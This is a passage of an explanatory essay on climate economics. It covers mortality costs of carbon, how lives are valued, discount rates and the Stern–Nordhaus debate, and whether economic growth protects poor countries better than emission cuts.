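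On the fitted curve, 4.1°C of warming raises the world's death rate by 3.8 percent. Extra deaths stay near 100,000 a year up to about 2°C of warming but exceed 4 million a year at 4°C. In the baseline scenario, warming reaches 4.1°C in 2100, and extra deaths between 2020 and 2100 total 83 million.

Bressler calls the number of deaths caused by one additional tonne of carbon dioxide the mortality cost of carbon. In the baseline it is 0.000226 by 2100, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, about what 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. Most of the deaths come late in the century, because each further rise in temperature kills more people when the world is already hotter. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 cause 5 deaths in 2046–50 and 40 in 2096–2100. The uncertainty is wide, and at the low end of the estimates the extra tonne saves lives by making winters milder.

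The mortality cost of carbon can be estimated without a price for a life or a discount rate, but comparing the deaths with the cost of cutting emissions requires both. Bressler valued a year of life at four times the world's average consumption, or nearly $48,000, wherever the person lived. Including deaths at that value raised the social cost of carbon from $37 to $258 a tonne, with a range of −$69 to $545 from uncertainty about deaths alone. If a year of life is valued at one times average consumption, the central figure is $135, and at 16 times it is $789.

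Including deaths also changed the best policy. In the 2016 version of DICE, it was to hold emissions roughly level until 2050 and then cut them gradually, allowing 3.5°C of warming by 2100. With deaths included, it was to make large cuts immediately and end emissions by 2050, which limited warming to 2.4°C. Extra deaths by 2100 fell from 83 million to 9 million. Deaths rise steeply at higher temperatures, so stopping earlier avoids the deadliest part of the warming. An extra tonne also does less harm on that path. It costs $158, and it takes 9,318 tonnes to cause one death.

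Bressler warns that this is not a definitive best policy, because he left the rest of DICE unchanged. The estimate of 83 million deaths is also based on much more warming than the 2.8°C that the UN Environment Programme now expects. At 2.8°C, his steep curve would give far fewer deaths and a lower mortality cost of carbon. In other respects his figures are too low, because he left out hunger, floods and infectious disease, and the added curve does not include what people spend to protect themselves from heat.

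His result also depends on giving all deaths the same value, which the IPCC judged in its 2014 assessment to be closer to the truth than valuing rich people's lives more. The early version of the Carleton study put the harm from deaths at $38 a tonne when the value of a death rose with income and fell with age, and at $149 when all deaths had the same value.

### The same deaths at four prices

A model with a single world region, like DICE, can't show who dies. Bressler's 2025 paper projects deaths in 184 countries up to 2300, using the climate, population and income projections of the GIVE model. It estimates that emitting 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide causes one extra death. That is less harm per tonne than in his first paper, mainly because the new paper has less warming and assumes that people become less vulnerable to heat as they get richer. If their vulnerability doesn't change, 2,542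 tonnes are enough to cause one death. Burke and colleagues found that rising income within a country doesn't consistently protect people, so the true figure may lie between the two.

Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have 83 percent of the deaths from climate change, while Europe has 2 percent. Niger has nearly twice as many as all of Europe, but if the value of a life is proportional to income, an average European death counts as much as 29 deaths in Niger. Bressler calculated the social cost of carbon in four ways, using the same deaths and lost harvests each time.

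| How the model values losses | Cost per tonne, in an average American's dollars | Cost per tonne, in a world-average person's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in proportion to income | $237 | $237 |
| All deaths at the world-average value | $380 | $380 |
| Equity weights on all losses | $3,567 | $574 |
| Equity weights, plus priority for the worst off | $11,839 | $2,095 |

The first two rows use no weights, so they have no reference income and the figure is the same in both columns. The last row counts a dollar as worth more to people who are badly off, and also gives extra weight to their welfare. Some philosophers and economists support this view, known as prioritarianism, but Bressler knows of no government that uses it to judge policies.

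Bressler concludes that the discount rate now matters less than the method used to value lives. The highest result from these methods is 50 times the lowest, while the discounting choices of Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus in 2007 differ by a factor of about four.

Much of the fiftyfold gap is a difference in units, though. An extra $3,567 matters as much to an average American as $574 does to a person with the world's average income. In world-average dollars, equity weights raise the cost by a factor of 2.4, which is less than the effect of the discounting dispute. Only the extra priority for the worst off raises it by more. The American figure should be compared with costs that average Americans pay, because both are then in the same dollars, and not with costs that poorer people pay.

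In Bressler's model, equity weights also reverse the usual ranking of Nordhaus's and Stern's choices. Without weights, Nordhaus's 2007 choices give a lower cost than Stern's, $72 against $317. With equity weights and American dollars, they give a higher cost, $4,934 against $2,074. Nordhaus set η at 2 and Stern set it at 1, and a higher η adds more to the cost through the weights than it removes through discounting.

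### Illness that doesn't kill

A farm worker whose kidneys fail slowly after years of working in heat may live for decades, and a count of deaths misses most of that harm. Health researchers often measure such harm in disability-adjusted life years, which are the sum of the years lost to early death and the years lived with illness, with the years of illness weighted by severity. Five years with an illness of severity 0.2 count as one lost year of healthy life.

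*A Breathtaking Gap in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Hsu, 2026) uses this measure for four groups of illness: mental illness, heart disease, chronic lung disease, and infections spread by insects and other animals. Counting only non-fatal harm and valuing each lost year at $100,000, it estimates a cost of $7.82 per tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with GIVE's estimate of $90 for deaths. Scaling the value of a year by income would make Hsu's figure much smaller, since a year of life at an income of $2,500 would be worth only about $7,800. Including more illnesses would make it larger.

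Economic theory can include illness, but the usual models do so poorly. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, values better health by what people would pay for it, just as economists value a lower risk of death. Hall and Jones add a term for health to their welfare formula, but they measure health by the death rate, so depression or a ruined knee doesn't count unless it causes death. They also assume that illness does not change the value of a dollar, though they accept that it could raise or lower it. For example, a sick person may get less from a holiday and more from a paid helper.

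### Counting the same loss twice

Adding a worker's full lost output to the value of a statistical life counts much of the loss twice. If a worker who produces $60,000 a year and consumes $45,000 dies in a heatwave, total output falls by $60,000. The worker would have consumed $45,000 of that, a loss the value of a statistical life already covers, and everyone else loses only the remaining $15,000. Hall and Jones calculate the value of a life to society this way, adding the person's own welfare to the difference between what they produce and what they consume. For most retired people this difference is negative.

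The risk of double counting is small in Bressler's first paper, because deaths accounted for less than $2 of the $37 he started with. It is larger for anyone who combines GIVE with the studies of temperature and GDP. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, separate market losses from non-market losses. Poorer harvests, higher energy bills and slower work already lower GDP, so a model that includes GDP losses should not add them again. Deaths, lost leisure and lost wildlife lower GDP only when they reduce production, so a model can add them with little double counting.

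Kopits and colleagues put eight GDP studies into one framework and counted only harm within the United States. Excluding the study by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, in which growth slows permanently, they estimated costs of $10 to $65 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030. For a subset of these studies, adding deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke gave a range of $46 to $99. These totals still omit most illness, including heat-related kidney disease, because researchers have turned little of the evidence into damage functions.

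They modeled losses from deaths and lost income together rather than adding separate estimates, because lower income affects the value of a death in two ways. It reduces what people would pay for safety, which lowers the value the model puts on each death. It also slows growth, which lowers the discount rate and raises the present value of future harm. In their results, using the GDP study with the largest loss of output gave the smallest cost from deaths.

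## How much should harm in the distant future count today?

Carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be warming the planet in 2300, but the cost of avoiding those emissions falls on people now. To compare the two, economists discount the later harm. A $1 million loss a century from now counts as about $249,000 today at a discount rate of 1.4 percent a year, and about $12,000 at 4.5 percent. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports that Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used roughly the lower rate and William Nordhaus the higher one.

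### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula for the discount rate is named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928. It starts from the welfare function, in which one more dollar is worth c^(−η) to a person who consumes c. Suppose that consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, and that society gives welfare δ (delta) percent less weight for each year until it occurs. Dividing the worth of a dollar in year t by the worth of a dollar today gives:

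e^(−δt) · (c₀ · e^(gt))^(−η) / c₀^(−η) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

Here c₀ is consumption today, and e^(gt) is the growth over t years. A future dollar therefore loses value at a yearly rate of:

r = δ + ηg

The term ηg reflects the expectation that later people will be richer. If consumption triples in 75 years, as in the earlier example, ηg cuts the weight of a future dollar to a third at η = 1. The rate of pure time preference, δ, measures impatience, giving less weight to later welfare simply because it comes later, even if people are no richer. At δ = 0.5 percent, it cuts the dollar's remaining value by almost another third.

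### Growth enters the sum twice

In the earlier example, one tonne of carbon dioxide caused about 75 cents of damage a year in a world 2°C warmer. That damage is a share of output, so it grows as the economy grows. If output grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is r, the present value of the yearly loss falls by only r minus 2 percent a year.

| Discount rate | Calculation | Present value of the damage from one tonne |
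|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $0.75 / 0.025 | $30 |
| 3% | $0.75 / 0.01 | $75 |
| 2% | $0.75 × 300 years | $225 |

At a discount rate of 4.5 percent, half of the total comes from the first 28 years. At 3 percent, it takes 69 years to reach half. At 2 percent, growth and discounting cancel out, so every year adds 75 cents and the total has no limit unless the modeller stops counting, here after 300 years.

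The discount rate and growth are separate in the table, but the Ramsey rule links them. If the population is constant, the damage grows at g and the discount rate is δ + ηg, so the present value of the yearly loss shrinks at δ + (η − 1)g. At η = 1 growth drops out of the formula. A richer world has more to lose, but each lost dollar matters less, and the two effects cancel. Faster growth makes the damage look smaller only if η is above 1.

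With Stern's values for δ and η, a tonne of emissions causes about $194 of damage over 300 years, whether the economy grows by 1 percent or 2 percent a year. With Nordhaus's values, it causes $30 of damage at 1 percent growth and $21 at 2 percent. Economic growth therefore doesn't make the estimated damage small without a high η or a high δ.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The Stern Review concluded that unchecked climate change would be as bad as losing 5 to 20 percent of consumption now and forever, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 percent of world output a year. Nordhaus, using his DICE model, recommended a modest carbon price that would rise slowly. *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014) gives the values behind his discount rate.

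| | Stern, 2006 | Nordhaus, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.3% | 2.5%, slowing to 1.5% |
| Discount rate (r) | 1.4% | 6.5% in 2015, falling to 4.5% in 2095 |

When Nordhaus put Stern's values for δ (impatience) and η (how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer) into his DICE model, the best carbon price rose about tenfold. He then kept δ near zero but raised η to 3, which brought the model's interest rate back in line with markets, and the price returned almost to where it had started. The gap between the two men's results therefore came from the overall discount rate, which depends on η as well as δ.

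In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis because its conclusions depended mainly on a very low discount rate. But he added that economists were much less sure which rate suits climate change than they usually admit.

### Does a later birth make someone count for less?

Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount the welfare of later generations, and many, but not all, of the 13 economists in Arrow's group agree. They allow one exception, for the chance that future people will never exist. Stern's δ of 0.1 percent a year represents the risk of human extinction, and it reduces the weight of people living a century from now by about a tenth. Nordhaus's 1.5 percent reduces it by more than three-quarters, and after two centuries a person's welfare counts for about a twentieth of what it would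 today.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, doubts that even extinction risk justifies much discounting. He argues that a constant rate fits only dangers that people can't influence. A richer society could deflect an asteroid, so that risk depends on policy. The remaining dangers, such as a nearby exploding star, are extremely unlikely in any one year.

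One argument for a higher δ is that governments answer to voters, and voters are impatient. Tarsney replies that many people regret their own impatience and would not want the government to copy it. He also cites the philosopher John Broome, who points out that future generations have no vote on decisions that profoundly affect them. And even if voters do favor the present, that doesn't settle what they ought to choose.

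A stronger argument against a low δ is that it would require too much sacrifice from people today. If capital earns 5 percent a year, a dollar invested now becomes $131 in a century. On Stern's values, people will then be 3.6 times as rich, so the $131 would bring them more than 30 times the welfare that the dollar brings now. A generation that followed this reasoning would invest most of its income. The philosopher Joseph Heath defends a positive δ partly to avoid such extreme sacrifice.

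Tarsney argues that excessive moral demands can't support discounting, and he compares the issue to global poverty. People who don't want to give away everything still have no reason to prevent one case of malaria in Belize instead of two in Ethiopia because Belize is closer. They should decide how much to give and then do as much good as they can with it. Any fixed positive discount rate (δ), applied over a long enough time, counts one lost limb as worse than a thousand later deaths. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* disputes Tarsney's view. But even if excessive demands could support discounting, the argument would be weaker for emissions than for charity. Few people think a country may cause a famine abroad to enrich itself, though it may limit the famine relief it sends.

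### The case for market rates

Nordhaus treats climate policy as one investment among many. Suppose a dollar spent on cutting emissions prevents $50 of damage in a century, while the same dollar invested at 5 percent would grow to $131. Cutting emissions would then leave later people $81 worse off than investing the dollar would. On this view, economists can observe the return on capital and should not override it with their personal ethics.

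The difficulty is choosing which return to use. Drupp and colleagues report that government bonds around the world have earned an average of 1.8 percent a year after inflation since 1900, and short-term government bills 0.8 percent. American guidance from 2003 used 7 percent, the average pre-tax return on private capital, for policies that displace private investment. That return includes a reward for taking risks. Over a century, a dollar becomes about $6 at 1.8 percent and about $870 at 7 percent. There is also often no market price for the periods that matter, because active securities markets extend a few decades at most, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy.

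The argument also assumes that someone invests the dollar and passes on the proceeds. If people spend it on holidays instead, those who suffer the damage in a century never receive the $131. Tarsney accepts that lost investment is a cost but thinks a government can count it directly by comparing what each use of the money would produce.

Discounting at market rates also makes the result depend on the state of financial markets. In *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) cite work showing that estimates of the social cost of carbon rose substantially as interest rates fell.

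### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting, asking which rate a government should use for projects whose effects last more than a century. They received 185 sets of numerical answers.

| | Median | Mean | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% |
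| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 1 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2% |

The recommended discount rates ranged from 0 to 10 percent, but 92 percent of the economists were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent, and more than three-quarters accepted 2 percent. They agreed much less about δ. About 38 percent put it at or very near zero, while the highest answer was 8 percent. Four-fifths thought that both ethics and market returns should influence the discount rate.

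Most of the economists did not simply follow the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own values into the rule, the average rate was 3.5 percent, more than a percentage point above what the economists recommended. Their comments suggest why, since those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than the others, and those who mentioned the growing scarcity of nature recommended rates about one point lower. In a later survey, philosophers as a group supported the same rate as economists, but for different ethical and practical reasons, according to *Philosophers reinforce economists' support for climate change mitigation*.

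Even within the agreed range of 1 to 3 percent, the choice of discount rate greatly changes the estimated damage from emissions. The GIVE model estimates the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $80 with a 3 percent rate, $185 with 2 percent and $308 with 1.5 percent. In 2023 the US government cut the central rate in its guidance from 3 to 2 percent, as *Circular A-4* (2025) describes, but in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restore the old guidance.

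### Why the rate might fall over time

Weitzman argued that if the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, governments should average the present values that the two rates produce instead of using the average rate, 4 percent.

| When a loss of $1,000 occurs | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $905 | $508 | $707 | 3.5% |
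| In 100 years | $370 | $1 | $185 | 1.7% |
| In 300 years | $51 | $0 | $25 | 1.2% |

At a discount rate of 7 percent, a distant loss counts for almost nothing today, so nearly all of the average present value comes from the case in which the rate is low. The further away the loss, the closer the effective rate gets to the lowest possible one.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this to the opinions of 2,160 economists, whose suggested discount rates averaged 4 percent. He recommended 4 percent for the first five years, 3 percent up to year 25, 2 percent up to year 75, 1 percent up to year 300 and zero after that. Under this schedule, $1,000 in a century is worth about $130 today, compared with $20 at a constant 4 percent. Britain and France adopted falling rates in the following years. The French schedule used 4 percent for the first thirty years and 2 percent after that.

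Uncertainty about growth leads to a similar result. People save more when they don't know how well off they will be, and a cautious government should do the same for later generations. In the American data, ordinary ups and downs in the economy lower the discount rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Uncertainty about the long-run trend matters much more. If average growth will be either 1 or 3 percent, with δ = 0 and η = 2, the rate falls from 3.8 percent today to 2 percent for harm three centuries away.

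Arrow and his co-authors, who included both Nordhaus and Weitzman, found a compelling case for discount rates that fall over time. They cite a study that derived such rates from two centuries of American interest rates. These rates raised the estimated social cost of a tonne of carbon from $10.70 to $19.50 when applied to an early estimate of climate damages.

They also identified a weakness in Weitzman's survey, which combines economists' disagreements about facts, such as future returns, with their disagreements about values, such as what people owe their descendants. Uncertainty about forecasts can justify averaging them, but combining independent forecasts reduces that uncertainty, so the discount rate then falls much more slowly over time. It is harder to explain why an average of moral opinions should be correct. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, adds that no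 standard form of social preference supports Weitzman's method in general.

Yet the social cost of carbon depends heavily on how people's preferences are averaged. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) estimates the time preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculates a cost of carbon for each person. The average of these costs is six times the cost for a person with average preferences, because the costs calculated for the most patient people are extremely high.

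The argument from uncertainty is also weaker for climate damage that grows with the economy. If discount rates are low because growth is slow, the future economy is smaller and so is the damage. At η = 1, as in the one-tonne example, the lower rate and the smaller damage cancel out.

### Should lives be discounted like money?

A future dollar counts for less partly because its owner will be richer, but being richer does not make someone's death any less bad. The welfare formula reflects this. A year of life in year t is worth u(c_t)/u′(c_t) dollars to the person who lives it, where c_t is consumption in that year, and the Ramsey rule multiplies each of those dollars by e^(−δt) · u′(c_t)/u′(c₀). Together they give:

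value today of a year of life in year t = e^(−δt) · u(c_t) / u′(c₀)

The term u′(c_t) cancels, which removes the discount for future people being richer. Richer people value each extra dollar less, but they would give up correspondingly more dollars for another year of life. Only δ still reduces the weight of a future life, so someone who sets δ at zero should not discount lives at all.

How much future deaths count today depends on how the modeller prices them. If the price stays fixed in dollars and the discount rate is 3 percent, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now. If the price instead rises by 1.5 percent a year along with income, one death today counts as much as about four.

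Tarsney gives an example of why losing years of life differs from losing income. Suppose a person who consumes $50,000 a year gets 100 units of welfare a year, and one who consumes $40,000 gets 90. Over a 100-year life, consuming $40,000 a year instead of $50,000 reduces total consumption by $1 million and total welfare by a tenth. Dying 20 years early also reduces consumption by $1 million, but it reduces welfare by a fifth.

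The main argument for discounting future lives is that without it, waiting always looks better. If $5,000 saves a child today, the same money invested at 5 percent could save 131 children in a century, provided that the cost of saving a child doesn't rise. By the same reasoning, the money should then stay invested for another century, and it would never save anyone. Tarsney describes this as a problem of endless compounding, which discounting doesn't reliably solve. A discount rate of 6 percent removes the reason to wait when money earns 5 percent, but not when it earns 7. A charity can avoid waiting forever by deciding how much good is enough and then acting.

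### One rate for many kinds of harm

More broadly, Tarsney argues that a single discount rate combines a moral view about later generations, a forecast of growth and an assumption about how much money matters to richer people. It works reasonably well for cars and clothes, which people can replace and which matter less to them the more they have, but less well for the harms that worry people most. Nobody can make many more tropical beaches, and people have become willing to spend more on protecting wilderness as they have grown richer. It fits deaths, displacement and the risk of a global catastrophe even less well.

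He proposes that analysts report five kinds of harm separately:

- lost consumption of ordinary goods
- damage to nature that people can't easily replace
- illness and displacement among the worst off
- deaths
- the risk of a permanent global catastrophe

They would also show separately what cutting emissions would cost rich and poor people, and say openly how much they think people today should sacrifice for people in the future. People could then see that a disagreement about, say, distant deaths is a moral one, which is hard to see when it appears only as a small difference in the discount rate.

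Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon and found that nearly half of the recent ones use a single discount rate without testing others. Fewer than 5 percent of those published in 2020–2025 use equity weights. Most of these studies thus count a dollar as worth less to people in the future because they will be richer, but count it as worth the same to rich and poor people today.

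But under his proposal, a government with five separate lists must still weigh deaths, beaches and income against each other when it sets a carbon price. Modellers can also address part of his criticism and still produce a total. GIVE already calculates deaths separately from lost harvests, and a modeller can let the value of nature rise with income. These changes work less well for catastrophe, because the Ramsey rule applies to small changes around a growth path that the policy does not alter.

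### When some future people are poorer than we are

If consumption falls, g is negative, and the term ηg raises the weight of future losses instead of lowering it. At the top of Bilal and Känzig's range, 3°C of warming would leave people in 2100 with about 70 percent of today's income, even if incomes would otherwise have tripled. A dollar they lose would count 1.4 times as much as a dollar lost today if η = 1, and about twice as much if η = 2, before any discount for impatience.

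The same can happen to some people while the average person gets richer. Suppose average income triples in 75 years, and nine-tenths of the damage falls on people three times as rich as those who pay for emission cuts today. The other tenth falls on people who consume a tenth as much as those who pay. With δ at zero, a lost dollar counts as 33 cents at η = 1 and 11 cents at η = 2 under the Ramsey rule for the average person. If the two groups are counted separately, it counts as $1.30 at η = 1 and $10.10 at η = 2. Most of that weight comes from the poorer group, so a higher η makes the harm count for more.

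Tarsney cites the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, who conclude that over long periods the right discount rate approaches the one that suits the worst-off people in the worst future. He accepts the reasoning but thinks it makes a yearly rate pointless, because the weight depends on how poor people are, not on when they live. If two people, one living 50 years from now and the other 100, will each consume half as much as the person who pays, a dollar is worth twice as much to both at η = 1. The equivalent discount rates are −1.4 percent a year for the first and −0.7 percent for the second.

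These weights can also weaken the case for climate policy, because some of the people who pay for it are poor. If a carbon price makes cooking fuel more expensive, each extra dollar a poor family pays counts for more than a dollar a rich family pays.

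## Does economic growth protect people better than cutting emissions?

A carbon price that makes cooking fuel more expensive takes money from families who might have spent it on a doctor or a stronger roof. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that helping poor countries grow might protect such families better than cutting emissions. In a 1992 article he warned against assuming that poor countries will be as poor when the climate changes as they are now. If their incomes grew as fast over the next forty years as over the previous forty, fewer people would depend on farming and more could afford to protect themselves. "Their best defense against climate change will be their own continued development," he wrote in an encyclopedia article on Econlib.

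In the same article, Schelling asked readers to imagine that the climate change expected by 2080 had already happened, starting in 1900. A 75-year-old couple living on the farm where they were born would probably say that tractors and electricity had changed their lives more. He added that if American farm productivity fell by a third over half a century, the country would reach its expected 2050 income in 2051. Both examples are from the United States, where farming and forestry make up less than 3 percent of output. In much of the developing world, 30 percent or more of the people live off the land, and Schelling accepted that they were far more vulnerable.

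Schelling then asked what poor countries would choose if rich countries offered to spend $200 billion a year on cutting emissions to benefit them fifty years later. They would probably ask for the money immediately. Tol (2026), in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate*, adds that rich countries give little aid and keep poor migrants out, yet many of their citizens would make sacrifices for poor people's grandchildren, who will probably be better off than poor people are today.

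One argument for cutting emissions is that causing harm is worse than failing to help. Tol answers that rich countries also cause harm when they stop migrants at the border, but that is a second wrong and does not excuse the harm from their emissions.

### How income protects people

A family with money can buy an air conditioner and pay the power bill. A brick house survives a storm that flattens one made of mud and tin, and a nearby clinic can treat the cholera that follows a flood. Office workers don't work outside in the heat, and they still get paid during a drought.

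Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that richer ones had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people, so some of the protection may come from good government rather than income. Hideki Toya and Mark Skidmore found in 2007 that education and openness to trade matter too. A 2008 study by Derek Kellenberg and Mushfiq Mobarak found that as poor countries get richer, disaster damage can rise before it falls, perhaps because people and factories move to exposed coasts.

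Bangladesh cut deaths from storms and floods without first becoming rich. Tol reports that single disasters there once killed hundreds of thousands of people and now kill hundreds, mainly because of early warnings and shelters. Foreign donors paid for much of this protection, and for the bed nets that helped to halve malaria deaths in Africa. But shelters don't protect houses or crops, and floods still do great material damage in Bangladesh.

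Most climate models leave out the way rising incomes make people less vulnerable to climate change, and Tol notes that only FUND consistently includes it. Nordhaus once told him that DICE left it out because, if growth both adds emissions and reduces vulnerability, the model might have several paths that appear optimal. Tol reran the 2016 version of DICE with falling vulnerability and found only one such path.

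Assuming that vulnerability falls, rather than stays constant, lowers the social cost of carbon by about $34 per tonne of carbon dioxide, while assuming that it rises adds about $16. Some economists assume that it rises because richer people, who have plenty of goods, care more about losing nature, which they can't replace. Even if vulnerability falls as Agarwala and Tol assume, a country that triples its income loses twice as many dollars at the same warming.

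Few economists have tested whether aid reduces climate damage more than emission cuts do. Tol did so in *Emission abatement versus development as strategies to reduce vulnerability to climate change* (2005), using his climate-economy model FUND. Aid was clearly better for Latin America and slightly worse for Asia. He now thinks the test understated the benefits of aid by treating it as a plain transfer of income, which left out cheap and effective measures such as shelters. He also thinks it overstated them by assuming steady progress, although much of the money for Africa's Great Green Wall, a project to hold back the desert, vanished or was misspent.

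### The Gates memo

Bill Gates, a major funder of global health, made a similar argument shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Gates (2025) calls climate change a very important problem but says it will not end humanity, and that poverty and disease will remain bigger threats to most poor people. He wants governments to judge climate spending by how much it improves lives, and writes that "development is adaptation." He cites a Climate Impact Lab finding that expected growth in poor countries cuts projected climate deaths by more than half, which matches the study by Carleton and colleagues.

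Gates's evidence on heat is disputed. He writes that heat deaths have been falling because more people can afford air conditioning, but the Lancet Countdown estimates that they have risen. That estimate leaves out adaptation such as air conditioning, so it can't show which claim is right.

His argument about the cost of saving a life is stronger. He reports that Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths. Bressler's 2025 estimate of one death for every 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide can be used to compare this with the cost of saving a life by cutting emissions.

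| Spending | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|
| Vaccines through Gavi | about $1,200 |
| Vaccines, other estimates | under $5,000 |
| Emission cuts at $20 a tonne | about $146,000 |
| Emission cuts at $100 a tonne | about $731,000 |

To match a vaccine that saves a life for $5,000, cutting emissions would have to cost less than 70 cents a tonne. The table leaves out other benefits of emission cuts, such as protecting harvests and cleaning the air, but those would have to be enormous to make up the difference. A charity that wants to save lives soon should therefore buy vaccines.

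A government can tax petrol without taking money from its vaccine budget. One critic quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Scientists criticize 'straw man' arguments in Bill Gates climate memo* doubted that money taken from climate programs would go to health. The economist Jeffrey Sachs also saw no reason to set poverty reduction against climate action, Futurism reported. The objection is weaker for aid budgets, where the two do compete for a shrinking total. Gavi will have 25 percent less money over the next five years than over the last five.

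The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe called the attack on doomsday predictions in Gates's memo a straw man, since scientists warn of growing suffering, not extinction. Skeptical Science's *On the Gates climate memo* agrees with Gates that aid cuts are alarming and that prosperity helps people cope, "at least up to a point". Hulme (2025), in *'Three Tough Truths About Climate'*, supports the memo and considers global temperature a poor policy target.

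Gates told reporters that he would accept 0.1°C of extra warming to be rid of malaria, according to SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025). Warming the world by that much takes about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which at Bressler's rate would kill about 30 million people by 2300. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so it would take about fifty years to kill as many. Gates's preference is reasonable because most malaria victims are small children and they are dying now, but the two harms are closer in size than they first appear.

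### Where growth is not enough

Growth may come too late for the people who need it most. If a country's income per person is $2,500 and grows by 1.5 percent a year, it will reach about $7,600 in 75 years, less than a tenth of American income today. If warming slows growth in hot countries, they will take even longer to reach that level.

Adaptation also costs money and doesn't protect everyone. In the high-emissions projection by Carleton and colleagues, Pakistanis spend far more on adaptation and still suffer far more extra deaths than the world average. Money also can't reverse some losses. A richer country can move people off an island lost to the sea, but it can't bring back the island, a dead reef or the people who died before the country became rich.

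Growth that runs on fossil fuels also adds to warming, but mostly when it happens in rich and middle-income countries. Gates notes that the 30 countries with the lowest scores on the UN's Human Development Index have an eighth of the world's people but only about a third of 1 percent of its output. If their share of emissions is similar to their share of output, they emit about 0.13 billion of the roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide the world emits each year. Tripling that for 75 years would add about 20 billion tonnes, or about 0.01°C of warming. Even if their energy were several times dirtier than average, concern for the climate would be a poor reason to deny them power stations.

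### What a 2°C limit costs

The IPCC's 2022 assessment compared many models of the cost of cutting emissions. In those that limit warming to 2°C, world output in 2050 is 1.3 to 2.7 percent lower than under the policies of 2020, and annual growth is 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points lower. Output at least doubles from 2020 to 2050 with or without the cuts. If it exactly doubles without them, limiting warming to 2°C delays the doubling by 7 to 14 months. Limiting warming to 1.5°C lowers 2050 output by 2.6 to 4.2 percent, a delay of about 14 to 22 months.

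These costs leave out the damage that the cuts prevent. The estimates also assume that all countries act together from 2025 at the latest, which has not happened. A late start requires faster cuts, which are very expensive in DICE. However, clean technology has become cheaper. Gates reports that solar power, wind power, batteries and electric cars now generally cost no more than the fossil-fuel versions. The IPCC warns that costs vary greatly between regions, and a small world average can hide a large loss in a country that depends on coal.

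Gates's strongest statistic concerns growth as a whole, which may prevent more heat deaths than any emission cut, but a 2°C limit would give up only a small part of that growth. In Carleton and colleagues' model, protection rises with the logarithm of income, and under high emissions it prevents 117 deaths per 100,000 people a year by 2100. If incomes triple by then, losing 2.7 percent of income would undo about 2.5 percent of that protection, causing roughly 3 more deaths per 100,000. Moving from high to moderate emissions would prevent 62. The high-emissions path is no longer plausible, so further cuts would prevent fewer than 62, but that number is about twenty times the 3 deaths caused by the lost income.

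Burning less coal and oil also saves lives immediately, because the smoke damages hearts and lungs. Jason West and colleagues estimated in 2013 that moderate worldwide emission cuts would prevent about 1.3 million early deaths from air pollution in 2050, give or take half a million. If world output doubles from $120 trillion to $240 trillion by then, average income will be about $25,000 per person. If preventing a death is valued at 125 times average income, as in the earlier American figures, those lives are worth about $4 trillion. If limiting warming to 2°C takes 2 percent of output, or $4.8 trillion, the benefits of cleaner air alone might cover most of the cost.

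Governments could prevent many of the same deaths more cheaply by putting filters on chimneys and exhausts, and as they do so, the extra benefit of climate policy shrinks. Many of the people saved are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would reduce the $4 trillion. But these benefits come within years and mostly near the people who pay for the cuts, so their value doesn't depend on the discount rate or on concern for foreigners.

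The IPCC finds that the economic benefits of limiting warming to 2°C exceed the costs, unless climate damage is at the low end of the estimates or the discount rate is high.

### Should rich countries stop growing?

The anthropologist Jason Hickel and the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis support degrowth, in which rich countries would plan for lower production and energy use while poor countries kept growing until their people had enough. Supporters of degrowth accept much of Schelling's case for development in poor countries but deny that rich countries need more output to live well. In 2019 Hickel and Kallis concluded that the world was very unlikely to cut emissions fast enough to limit warming to 2°C while its economy kept growing.

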